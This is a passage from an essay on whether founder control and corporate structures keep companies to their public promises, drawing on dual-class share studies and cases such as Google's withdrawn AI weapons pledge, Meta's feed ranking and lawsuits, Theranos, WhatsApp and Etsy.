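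Lévesque relies on pressure from campaigners, activist shareholders and securities law. A stock market listing weakens the incentive to put the mission first, but it also subjects the company to stricter disclosure rules and brings in new shareholders who can protest. The disclosure rules may make a company more honest without making it behave better, because it can comply by promising less. SpaceX did this when it warned that Mars might never be profitable, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing leaves the company "wiggle room".

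Tallarita wants governments to control AI with the kind of exceptional measures they use for nuclear weapons and biological hazards. Unlike a company's internal structure, law can bind every competitor at once. If only Larkspur refuses to sell recordings of patients, investors can put their money into a rival that sells them. A law against such sales would remove the rival's advantage.

The usual reply is that lawmakers are slow and companies lobby them. AI companies can release several new systems in the time it takes to pass one law, and the capital that puts pressure on a mission can also pay for lobbyists. Regulators often depend on the same companies for technical knowledge. Lévesque takes this problem seriously too. The Berkman Klein Center's *Smoke and Mirrors?* (2025) describes an earlier paper in which Lévesque asked who really controls AI regulation and recommended building the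 government's own capacity and making better use of private expertise.

These are good reasons to doubt that regulation will arrive quickly or work perfectly, but they don't make internal structures any stronger. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) argues that past experience with dangerous technologies should guide both outside regulation and companies' internal governance. Tallarita also accepts that internal governance has a role until governments act. Until then, a company's conduct will depend heavily on the founders, directors or trustees who control it.

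## Whether founder control keeps a company to its purpose

If founder control protects a company's mission, then when promises to the public become expensive to keep, companies whose founders hold most of the votes should break them less often than similar companies whose shareholders can replace the board. Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument gives no reason to expect this, because a founder whom nobody can dismiss is as free to break a promise as to keep it. People who think financial pressure overrides every internal structure would also expect little difference.

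Researchers have mostly studied whether dual-class companies are worth more or less to their shareholders, rather than whether founder control keeps a company to its purpose. Adams and Ferreira (2026) review that work in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* and say researchers still need to find out whether extra votes help chief executives carry out their visions.

### Extra votes and the value of a company

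*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) examined American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. The study measured value by Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets, and adjusted it for industry. Among dual-class companies, q was higher where insiders owned more of the equity and lower where they held more of the votes. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about founders with small stakes. But dual-class companies were reliably less valuable than all other companies in only one type of analysis.

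The study's main weakness is that something else might explain both insiders' voting power and the company's value. Gompers and colleagues tried to address this by predicting which companies would have dual-class shares from features they had when they listed, such as being named after a person. Adams and Ferreira object that a company named after a person probably still has a founder or family involved, which can affect its value directly. In the analyses that used these predictions, the link between insiders' votes and company value almost disappeared, while the link between their equity and company value mostly held up. The study is therefore better evidence that insiders' equity raises a company's value than that their votes lower it. Its sample was also largely family and media businesses, and its data end before Google listed.

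*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) examines how the valuation gap between dual-class and single-class companies changes as they age. It uses American listings from 1980 to 2019 and matches 563 dual-class companies with single-class ones of similar size and profitability in the same industry. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the single-class companies, a premium of 14%. By about the seventh year, the premium had become a discount of roughly 0.2 in q.

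Founders seem to account for much of the early premium. The premium, about 0.7, appeared only in dual-class companies where a founder under 49 still had a top job. Over the first eight years, insiders' average equity fell from 44% to 34%, and the gap between their votes and their equity widened from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount appeared mainly where that gap had grown. Goshen and Hamdani can cite the early years to support their view, and Bebchuk and Kastiel can cite the later ones.

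However, Cremers and colleagues warn that companies do not adopt dual-class shares at random. A company whose shares are in high demand can get a high price for them and also insist on extra votes for its founder. The premium then shrinks as investors lose enthusiasm, even if founder control caused neither the high price nor the decline.

### How long founders stay

Adams and Ferreira also collected their own data on 3,290 American companies that listed between 2000 and 2025, to test whether extra votes keep chief executives in their jobs, as critics fear and defenders hope. Over the ten years after a listing, a chief executive could expect to stay 6.2 years at a dual-class company and 6.5 years at a single-class one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Founder chief executives stayed seven weeks longer at dual-class companies than at single-class ones, which could also be due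 to chance. But founders stayed about 1.1 years longer than other chief executives.

The study is limited in two ways as evidence about purpose. Its data usually don't cover a company after it is bought, and a founder can leave the top job and still control the company. Google's founders, Page and Brin, left their executive posts in 2019 but kept their votes.

A smaller study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), which Adams and Ferreira describe, did track whether companies were sold. It compared 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Each year about 7% of chief executives in each group resigned or lost their jobs without a sale. But buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and 16% of the dual-class ones. Since a buyer may drop a company's mission, this is the best statistical evidence that founder control can protect one, but it is weak because the study did not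 record what happened to any company's mission. An older study of 142 companies that switched to dual-class shares found that they were acquired as often as similar single-class companies.

### Returns after a listing

Dual-class shares have become much more common since Google listed. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 37 dual-class companies among the 90 American listings of 2025, or 41%. Among technology companies it was 15 of 31. In 2004, Google's year, the overall figure was 7%. (Adams and Ferreira put the 2025 figure at about 35%, partly because they exclude one common tax-driven structure.)

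Ritter also calculated investors' three-year returns on each listing from 1980 to 2024, starting from the first day's closing price. The last column of the table shows these returns minus those of companies with a similar market value and book-to-market ratio.

| Type of company | Listings | Average three-year return | Difference from similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
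| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Outside technology, dual-class and single-class companies did about equally badly once Ritter compared them with similar companies. Within technology, dual-class companies did 21 points better than single-class ones. The difference is large, but a few huge successes can lift the average of 309 companies, and 56 dual-class technology companies listed in 2021 alone. Ritter gives no statistical test of the difference. The comparison also covers only three years, and the discount that Cremers and colleagues found appears well after that.

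### Why the results conflict

Researchers disagree partly because they study different companies. A sample made up mostly of old family newspapers will probably give a different answer from one made up mostly of young software companies, even if extra votes have the same effect on companies of the same age. The companies that can demand dual-class shares have also changed. In the 1990s, few of them were the technology companies that investors most wanted to own.

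The studies also differ in whether they measure valuations or returns. Suppose Larkspur would be worth $1 billion with one vote per share, but investors expect founder control to waste a tenth of that, so they pay $900 million for the company. If they are right, their $900 million will grow at the same rate as the $1 billion would have. A study of valuations would find a 10% discount, while a study of returns would find no difference. Gompers and colleagues found much the same pattern, with lower valuations where insiders had more votes but no unusual returns.

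High returns also don't prove that founder control creates value. Investors may have been too pessimistic at the listing, or they may have demanded a lower price because a controlling founder is a risk.

None of these figures measures whether a company kept to its purpose, and they can even be misleading. If Larkspur sold its recordings of patients for $10 million, its value would probably rise. If it refused, a study of share prices might count the refusal as a cost of founder control. Learning anything about purpose requires looking at what a company promised and what it did.

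### Google's promises

Google is a good case because Page told investors in 2004 that founder control would help it meet a responsibility to the world. By 2018 Page and Brin together had just over half the votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and they have kept control since, so no bidder or investment fund could force them to abandon a promise.

Google's best-known promise was "don't be evil", an early motto that it included in its listing documents and its code of conduct. The motto was too vague for anyone to enforce. In 2018 the company removed it from the opening of the code and left it in the last line. Page and Brin could have stopped this change, and no investor could have forced it. However, moving a slogan is weak evidence that the company's conduct changed.

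Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used artificial intelligence to analyse drone footage, was a more serious test. Google had agreed to work on it, but in 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

The founders could have refused the contract at the start, but their control did not keep Google out of the project. They could also have kept the contract despite the protest. The pressure to leave came from employees, who had few votes but had skills Google needed. Defenders of founder control can fairly say that it made leaving easier, since other shareholders could not punish the board for turning down the Pentagon's money.

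Soon after the protest, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). This was a much better promise than "don't be evil" because outsiders could check whether Google was keeping it. However, it was only a statement on Google's website, so the company could delete it at will.

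### Removing the pledge on weapons

In February 2025 Google deleted the list. *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used, and governments and international bodies had published their own frameworks for it. Google also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. It thought democracies should win, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Under the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and said it would assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh" the risks.

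If hostile governments are building AI weapons, a company that refuses to help a democracy defend itself may make the world more dangerous. But Google could have made a narrower exception for defence and still ruled out the surveillance on its old list.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that the new wording was vague enough to allow work on weapons and surveillance. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) called the change a broken commitment. The critics are right about the most important difference, which is that the new principles leave Google to judge each case instead of ruling out certain kinds of work as the old ones did.

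Page and Brin had enough votes to replace the board if it would not keep the pledge, so they either agreed with the change or chose not to prevent it. Google faced strong competitors and a government that was an important customer and regulator, though it was not short of money. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the government asked for the change.

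### The Pentagon contract of 2026

In April 2026, Google signed a contract that allowed the Pentagon to use its AI for classified work. According to *I Feel Ashamed of My Work* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a BBC report, the Pentagon may use the technology for any lawful government purpose, but the contract says it should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google's old pledge had ruled out weapons whether or not a human supervised them.

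Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued that even these limits had no legal force. According to Fortune (2026), Turner wrote that Google could not veto particular uses and had agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request. Google told the BBC that it reviews all such contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, but those principles no longer contain the list that would have ruled out weapons.

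In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner describes trying to get better terms by sending Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal for contract language and oversight. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and it went no further. Google's managers had therefore seen an alternative, although the Pentagon might not have accepted it. DeepMind could not easily refuse the work, since its founders had failed to win independence from Google.

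Hassabis and DeepMind pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner points out that Hassabis now says "nothing's changed about our principles", although he co-wrote the post that announced the removal of the weapons ban. His statement is hard to reconcile with that post, unless he means some broader principle that the old list applied.

Employees protested again. Some signed a letter asking Google to reject all classified work, and DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Several people resigned, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had also objected to Google's supply of AI tools to Israel's military (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google did not withdraw this time. Liguori told the BBC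 that colleagues were afraid of retaliation, while Google said it had strict policies against retaliation.

Google might have behaved the same way without founder control. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and a startup called Reflection signed similar contracts, according to Wang. SpaceX has a controlling founder, but Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have one vote per share and no majority shareholder. Their similar choices suggest that competition and the government's demands mattered more than who held the votes. However, most of these companies had never made Google's promise, so they were not breaking one by signing.

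Google's record shows that founder control is not enough to preserve a pledge, even at a company with plenty of money. Founder control may still have helped, since the pledge lasted more than six years and ordinary shareholders might have pushed Google to drop it sooner. That can't be tested, because there is no equivalent of Google without controlling founders to compare it with.

### What evidence would settle the question

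A better test would track whether companies keep their promises instead of how their share prices move. Researchers could collect specific promises from many companies and have reviewers judge every year whether each company had kept them, without knowing who controls it. Deleting a promise would count as breaking it. The researchers could then compare companies where a sunset clause ended the founder's extra votes on a fixed date with similar companies where the founder kept them.

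Suppose the first group broke 4% of its promises each year before the date and 9% each year afterwards, while the second group's rate rose from 4% to 6% over the same period. The first group's rate would have risen by three percentage points more than the second's. If the groups were otherwise alike, the end of founder control would explain that difference, which would be good evidence that founder control had protected those promises.

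Companies with sunset clauses may differ in other ways from companies without them. Adams and Ferreira cite research showing that companies with controlling founders are less likely than other dual-class companies to accept sunset clauses based on time or ownership. Founders who do accept them may care less about control, or may have had less bargaining power. Most existing clauses also depend on whether the founder transfers or sells shares, so the founder can influence when they take effect.

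Studying a law that ended extra votes at every company would avoid much of this problem, and Belgium passed such a law in 1934. Moortgat and colleagues, whose study Adams and Ferreira also review, found that share prices rose at companies that had adopted dual-class shares later and fell slightly at those that had started with them. But this study also measured value to shareholders. A similar study of whether companies keep their promises would also need to record what they gave up to keep each one, because a company that turns down a large military contract has shown more commitment than one that was never offered a contract.

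## Whether sincere intent is enough

A founder may sincerely want to help the public, never waver, and have the votes to act on that aim. Harm can still follow in four ways. The founder may be wrong about what helps people. Bad news may not reach the founder. The company may reward staff for results it can measure, at the expense of results it can't. A founder who believes in the project may lie to keep it alive.

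### When staff neglect what nobody measures

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the problem with rewards in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. A bigger reward for the measured task makes the employee work harder at it. If the two tasks compete for time and energy, the employee does less of the other. For example, a school that pays teachers for test scores may get higher scores and less teaching of anything the tests leave out.

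Larkspur's product team has a similar choice. It divides its effort between growth, *g*, which means signing up patients, and safety, *s*, which means looking for dangerous mistranslations. Larkspur can count patients, but a wrong dose may not come to light for years. The team therefore gets a bonus of *w* for each unit of growth work and nothing for safety. Its members do care about patients, so each unit of safety work is worth 6 to them. The effort costs them

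½ × (*g*² + *g* × *s* + *s*²)

The middle term makes the tasks compete, because doing more of one makes each extra unit of the other more tiring. The team adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it is worth:

*g* + *s*/2 = *w*

*s* + *g*/2 = 6

By the second equation, every two extra units of growth work reduce safety work by one unit. Suppose a unit of growth work is worth $1 million to the public and a unit of safety work is worth $3 million.

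| Bonus (*w*) | Growth work | Safety work | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | $16 million |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | $14 million |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | $12 million |

Doubling the bonus triples growth work, so every figure Larkspur tracks improves while the public loses a quarter of the benefit. Nobody has stopped caring about patients, and the team values safety work at 6 in every row. But the founder's concern makes no difference unless it changes what the company rewards.

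Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who cares about the unmeasured task may do best to reward the measured one weakly or not at all. The employer can also give the two tasks to different people. A separate safety team would fit this advice, though it would need the power to delay a launch that the growth team wanted.

The result depends on the tasks competing. If safer translations attracted more patients, a growth bonus could encourage safety work too. That is most likely where users can see a danger and leave, and least likely where the harm appears late or falls on people other than the users.

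### What Meta's other shareholders want

Mark Zuckerberg has controlled Meta, formerly Facebook, since it went public. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he holds 341.8 million shares with ten votes each, which give him most of his 60.8% of the votes. Those shares make up about 13.5% of the equity. He is also chairman and chief executive.

In May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted 3.65 billion to 1.31 billion against a proposal for one vote per share, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). *Meta AGM Results*, a blog post by corpgov, recalculates the results without Zuckerberg's votes, assuming that he cast them all against the shareholders' proposals. This is reasonable, since the board he chairs opposed every one.

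| Shareholder proposal | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Annual vote on executives' pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Publish results by class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on use of data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Report on human rights checks | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

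The other shareholders clearly want more power over Meta, but they showed little interest in using it to reduce social harm. They rejected the child safety proposal by about eight to one, although it asked Meta to consider rewarding a task that executives might otherwise neglect. Some may care about children but think the report would be useless. Support for such proposals also varies. The sponsors of a 2025 human rights proposal calculated that it won more than 46% of the votes cast by independent shareholders, according to *Meta SEC Filing* (2026).

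The other shareholders do not want to remove Zuckerberg either. Without his own votes, he would still have had 79% support as a director. If every share had carried an equal vote, he would probably have stayed in charge in 2026, but he would have had more reason to listen to other shareholders. Meta's board defends the present arrangement, saying it lets managers focus on the long term.

### A ranking change meant to improve well-being

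In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said research linked such contact to well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on the site. Facebook had already reduced the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. He was therefore willing to let time on the site fall, even though investors watched that figure closely.

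*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked documents, describes the points system Facebook's engineers used to measure meaningful interactions. A "like" earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, adjusted for how close the people were. But people also write long comments when they are furious. Facebook's researchers reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages.

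Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts that its system predicted users would reshare in long chains. Facebook did this for political and health posts, and in 2020 staff asked Zuckerberg to go further. According to an internal memo quoted by the Journal, he was open to testing the idea but would not adopt it if it significantly reduced "meaningful interactions", a measure Facebook had introduced to represent well-being. He knew about the problem, but he was now weighing a safety measure against that metric. Facebook replied that its ranking had not caused the world's divisions, and in 2021 it began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

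Another of the company's fixes involved no such trade-off. The Washington Post article *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting the angry emoji were especially likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook cut the emoji's weight to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and were just as active on the site.

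It is harder to show that the ranking changed what people believe. For *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News But Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some American users' Facebook feeds for three months around the 2020 election. Those users saw much less political news, including news from unreliable sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment did not test the effect of removing reshared posts for everyone or for several years.

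### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, that killed thousands and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalists had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook for years. The 2018 ranking change came after both the posts and the campaign, so it could not have caused either.

A United Nations fact-finding mission investigated the violence. Its *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate, in a country where most users treated it as the whole internet. The mission found the company's response slow and ineffective, and based this finding partly on its own experience. It made four reports about a post that targeted a human rights defender, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke no rules. Facebook removed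 it weeks later, after the mission used a personal contact at the company. The mission did not establish how much violence Facebook posts had caused, and called for an independent investigation.

Facebook commissioned its own review from BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on social responsibility. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) found that people had used the site to incite violence offline. BSR also said that Myanmar's problems went far beyond Facebook, which could not solve them alone. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough.

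*Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018), a Reuters investigation, helps explain the failure. In early 2015 Facebook could easily count its new users in Myanmar, but only two of the people reviewing reported posts could speak Burmese. That year David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, warned staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. It is unclear how much of this Zuckerberg knew before the violence of 2017.

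### The 2026 cases over young users

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their addictive designs had harmed her. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the verdict survived a challenge in June. Meta then appealed, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

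Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and the companies have settled several of the test cases chosen by courts. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with two teenagers in October, one just before their trial and one during jury selection. That left Snap as the only defendant. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. These settlements don't show whether the companies caused the harm, and Meta denies designing its products to addict young people.

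New Mexico won a separate case about child safety. A jury imposed a $375 million penalty in March, and in August the judge added $567 million and ordered changes, including a 90-hour monthly limit for users under 18, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

The largest case, brought by a group of states, went to trial in Oakland, California, in August. The states accused Meta of hiding research, and The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) reports that one internal document described teenagers as "hooked". Meta settled in the second week, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, and agreed to pay nearly all the states up to about $17 billion over ten years. Even if Meta pays the full amount, the average annual payment will be only about 2% of its 2025 operating profit.

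The new rules may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these terms for users under 18, among others:

- **Time.** A limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift.
- **Design.** No counts of likes, no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures, and an option to turn off personalised feeds.
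- **Oversight.** An independent auditor with broad access to information, who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am. These limits depend on other platforms because teenagers who run out of time on Instagram can open a rival app, a problem that a new board at Meta could not solve alone.

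The ban on cosmetic filters reverses a decision that Massachusetts attributed to Zuckerberg himself. In a 2023 lawsuit, the state alleged that several senior executives had supported such a ban but that he rejected it in 2020, citing demand for the filters and a lack of evidence that they caused harm. If so, he may have sincerely disagreed with his executives, but they had no way to overrule him, and the states did not do so until about six years later.

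A second New Mexico case, about privacy and content on Facebook, is harder to explain as an honest mistake. In September 2026 a jury found that Facebook had misled users in the state, and in October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge identified 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, many by Zuckerberg or his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg. He found that Facebook kept making promises after employees warned that it could not keep them. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the judge called the deception intentional. Meta argued that the state had not shown that anyone there relied on the statements or was harmed by them, and it says it will win on appeal.

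### Theranos and the limits of a large stake

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. She said she wanted people to discover illness early enough that nobody would lose a loved one too soon. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company, writes that a 2013 change gave each of her shares 100 votes and raised her voting power to 99.7%. She was dishonest even though she also owned about half the equity, and so had far more to lose than Zuckerberg from a decision that damaged her company.

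Holmes's directors included two former secretaries of state, a former defence secretary and retired military commanders. One was a former heart surgeon, but none was an expert in laboratory testing. Theranos offered more than 200 tests, but its own machine could run only about a dozen. Theranos ran the rest on other companies' equipment. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, said in 2018 that Theranos had raised more than $700 million by deceiving investors. It had told them to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, but it earned little more than $100,000 that year. A jury convicted Holmes in 2022 on four counts of defrauding investors, though it acquitted her of defrauding patients. The judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

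Tyler Shultz, a young employee, wrote to Holmes in 2014 about unreliable test results. He also told his grandfather George Shultz, a director, who believed Holmes instead. Another employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Its inspectors found failures that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos later cancelled two years of results from its own machines.

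According to Carreyrou, Theranos's directors had already decided in 2008 to replace Holmes as chief executive, after learning that she had exaggerated the company's sales prospects. She talked them out of it in a meeting of about two hours, then dismissed two of the executives who had raised the alarm.

Holmes may have sincerely believed that the machine would eventually work. That belief could have made lying easier, because a founder who expects to save many lives can see a false claim as a way to get more time. Treating passion for a mission as a sign of honesty is therefore risky.

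### What a power to overrule could fix

Rewards that favour a measured goal are the easiest of the four problems to correct. Anyone with authority over the company can weaken a bonus, start measuring what staff neglect, or let a safety team block a launch. The founder is often best placed to do this. An outsider's power matters when the founder defends the metric, as Zuckerberg reportedly did in 2020. But that power helps only if the outsider wants something other than growth, and most of Meta's shareholders voted against even a report on tying executive pay to child safety.

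An overseer can correct a founder's mistaken belief only by having a better one. Goshen and Hamdani would point out that the overseer may be mistaken instead. Suppose a founder has 100 plans, of which 10 would do harm, and an overseer vetoes 80% of the harmful plans and 20% of the good ones. The overseer then blocks 8 harmful plans and 18 good ones. The veto is worthwhile only if the average harmful plan does more than 2.25 times as much harm as the average good plan does good. A veto therefore makes most sense for decisions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. An overseer with relevant knowledge would also block fewer good plans.

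Extra votes do little when bad news doesn't reach the people who hold them. A director who could overrule Zuckerberg on Myanmar would still have needed someone who read Burmese to report what was happening there. The better remedy is a source of information that managers don't control, such as the auditor in the states' settlement.

Stopping a deceitful founder requires both the power to remove them and information that doesn't come from them. Directors who rely on the founder for their facts may never see a reason to act. Theranos's directors had enough evidence to remove Holmes in 2008, but she persuaded them to keep her. By 2015, it took a journalist, former employees and government inspectors, who didn't need her permission or votes, to expose what the company was doing.

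## Whether promises survive a sale or a change of owners

Founders who sell a company often promise that its users will notice no difference. Once the sale closes, the buyer decides whether to keep that promise, unless somebody else has the right to object. The table ranks five companies by how firmly their promises were secured in writing.

| Company | New owners | Form of the promise | Who could enforce it | How long it lasted |
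|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Facebook, 2014 | Public statements | No user | 11 years |
| Etsy | Public shareholders, 2015 | Private certificate | The certifier, by withdrawing it | Under 3 years after listing |
| DeepMind | Google, 2014 | Agreement on an ethics board | DeepMind, if anyone | Unclear |
| xAI | SpaceX, 2026 | Legal status | Mainly shareholders and directors | 14 months, ending before the sale |
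| Ben & Jerry's | Unilever, 2000; Magnum, 2025 | Contract and independent board | Some directors, on some points | About 20 years |

WhatsApp's unenforceable promise lasted much longer than xAI's legal status, so legal form explains only part of what happened.

### WhatsApp and advertising

Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded the messaging app WhatsApp, whose motto was "No ads! No games! No gimmicks!" (Marketing Brew, 2025). In February 2014 they agreed to sell it to Facebook for $16 billion, plus $3 billion in shares that the founders and staff would receive over four years. Facebook (2014) said that WhatsApp would operate independently and that Koum would join Facebook's board.

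Koum told users the same day that they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication", in a post that NDTV reproduced. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that he did not think advertising was the right way to make money from messaging. The campaign group EPIC (2014) asked the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, to block the sale because Facebook had a habit of absorbing user data from the companies it bought. Koum replied in a post that "our principles will not change" and that speculation to the contrary was irresponsible (WhatsApp, 2014).

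The price made this promise hard to keep. Facebook paid $19 billion for WhatsApp, or about $42 for each of its roughly 450 million monthly users. Users paid 99 cents a year after a free first year, so Facebook would have needed more than 40 years of fees to recover its money, unless WhatsApp grew enormously or found another source of revenue.

Users had no contract that ruled out advertising, but the founders had some financial protection. Acton told Forbes in 2018 that their contract let them collect their remaining shares early if Facebook began making money from WhatsApp without their consent. When he tried to use the clause, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring the idea. Acton left in 2017 and gave up about $850 million in shares, which is strong evidence that he meant what he had said. Koum left in 2018. The clause could make advertising more expensive for Facebook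 while the founders waited for their shares, but it could not protect users after that.

In 2016, after Facebook had bought it, WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook, which could use them to target advertisements. The next year, the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for saying during the merger review that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services. The fine was well under 1% of the purchase price and did not undo the sale.

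Meta, formerly Facebook, denied as late as 2023 that it was considering ads in WhatsApp, according to Marketing Brew, but announced them in June 2025. The ads appear in the Updates tab, which 1.5 billion people open each day, and not in private chats. PPC Land reports that Meta targets them using people's location, language, the channels they follow and information from any Instagram or Facebook accounts they have connected. Meta says messages remain encrypted, so it cannot read them.

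Bloomberg Law's *WhatsApp to Show Ads, Offer Paid Subscriptions for First Time* (2025) describes WhatsApp's advertisements as a possible new source of revenue while Meta spends heavily on artificial intelligence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *As WhatsApp Evolves — Now With Ads — So Should the Rules* (2025) objects that the advertisements push a private messaging service further towards social media.

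Users gained from Facebook's ownership too. WhatsApp dropped its annual fee in 2016 and finished encrypting all messages the same year. It now has more than 3 billion monthly users, according to TechCabal's *Meta says your WhatsApp Updates, which houses Status, will now have ads*. Meta can also argue that it has kept Koum's promise because an advertisement in a separate tab does not interrupt anyone's communication. That is a fair reading of his sentence, but it is hard to reconcile with "No ads!"

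### Etsy's certificate

Etsy, an online market for handmade and vintage goods, became a certified B Corporation in 2012. The nonprofit B Lab gives this certification to companies that score well on their treatment of workers, communities and the environment. The certification is separate from the legal status of a public benefit corporation. B Lab can withdraw it but cannot force a company to do anything.

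Etsy went public in 2015 with a stated mission "to reimagine commerce in ways that build a more fulfilling and lasting world". To keep its B Corp certification, B Lab's rules required it to become a public benefit corporation by 2017. This would have turned a voluntary commitment into a duty for directors, but holders of two-thirds of the shares had to approve the change.

Etsy's deadline to become a public benefit corporation came at a bad time. The company had lost almost $30 million in 2016, and its share price was well below its level on the first day of trading. In May 2017 the hedge fund black-and-white Capital disclosed a stake of about 2% and called for lower spending and a possible sale. The same day, Etsy's board announced that Josh Silverman, one of its directors, would replace Chad Dickerson as chief executive. Over the next two months Etsy cut more than a fifth of its staff.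 Late that year it decided against becoming a public benefit corporation and let its B Corp certification lapse.

Etsy said that converting to a public benefit corporation would be complicated and untested for a company that was already listed. No listed company had done it at the time, and the software company Veeva became the first in 2021. But Etsy could have put the conversion to a shareholder vote, and it chose not to.

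Etsy's new managers avoided a legal duty that might have made later cost cuts harder to defend. Shareholders did extremely well under them. The value of goods sold on Etsy rose from $3.3 billion in 2017 to $10.3 billion in 2020, helped by the pandemic. Sellers gained many more customers, but Etsy also raised its fee on a $100 sale from $3.50 to $5 in 2018 and to $6.50 in 2022, when thousands of sellers went on strike.

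Etsy still pursued some of the goals the certificate measured after losing it. In 2019, for example, it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries. Etsy was also losing money and might have had to cut staff under any owners. The case shows that a label a company can give up with few consequences is weak protection during a financial crisis, when a mission needs protection most.

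### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders wanted a say over how Google used their work. When they sold the company to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million, Google agreed to set up an ethics board. The founders also said Google had accepted a ban on military use of their technology.

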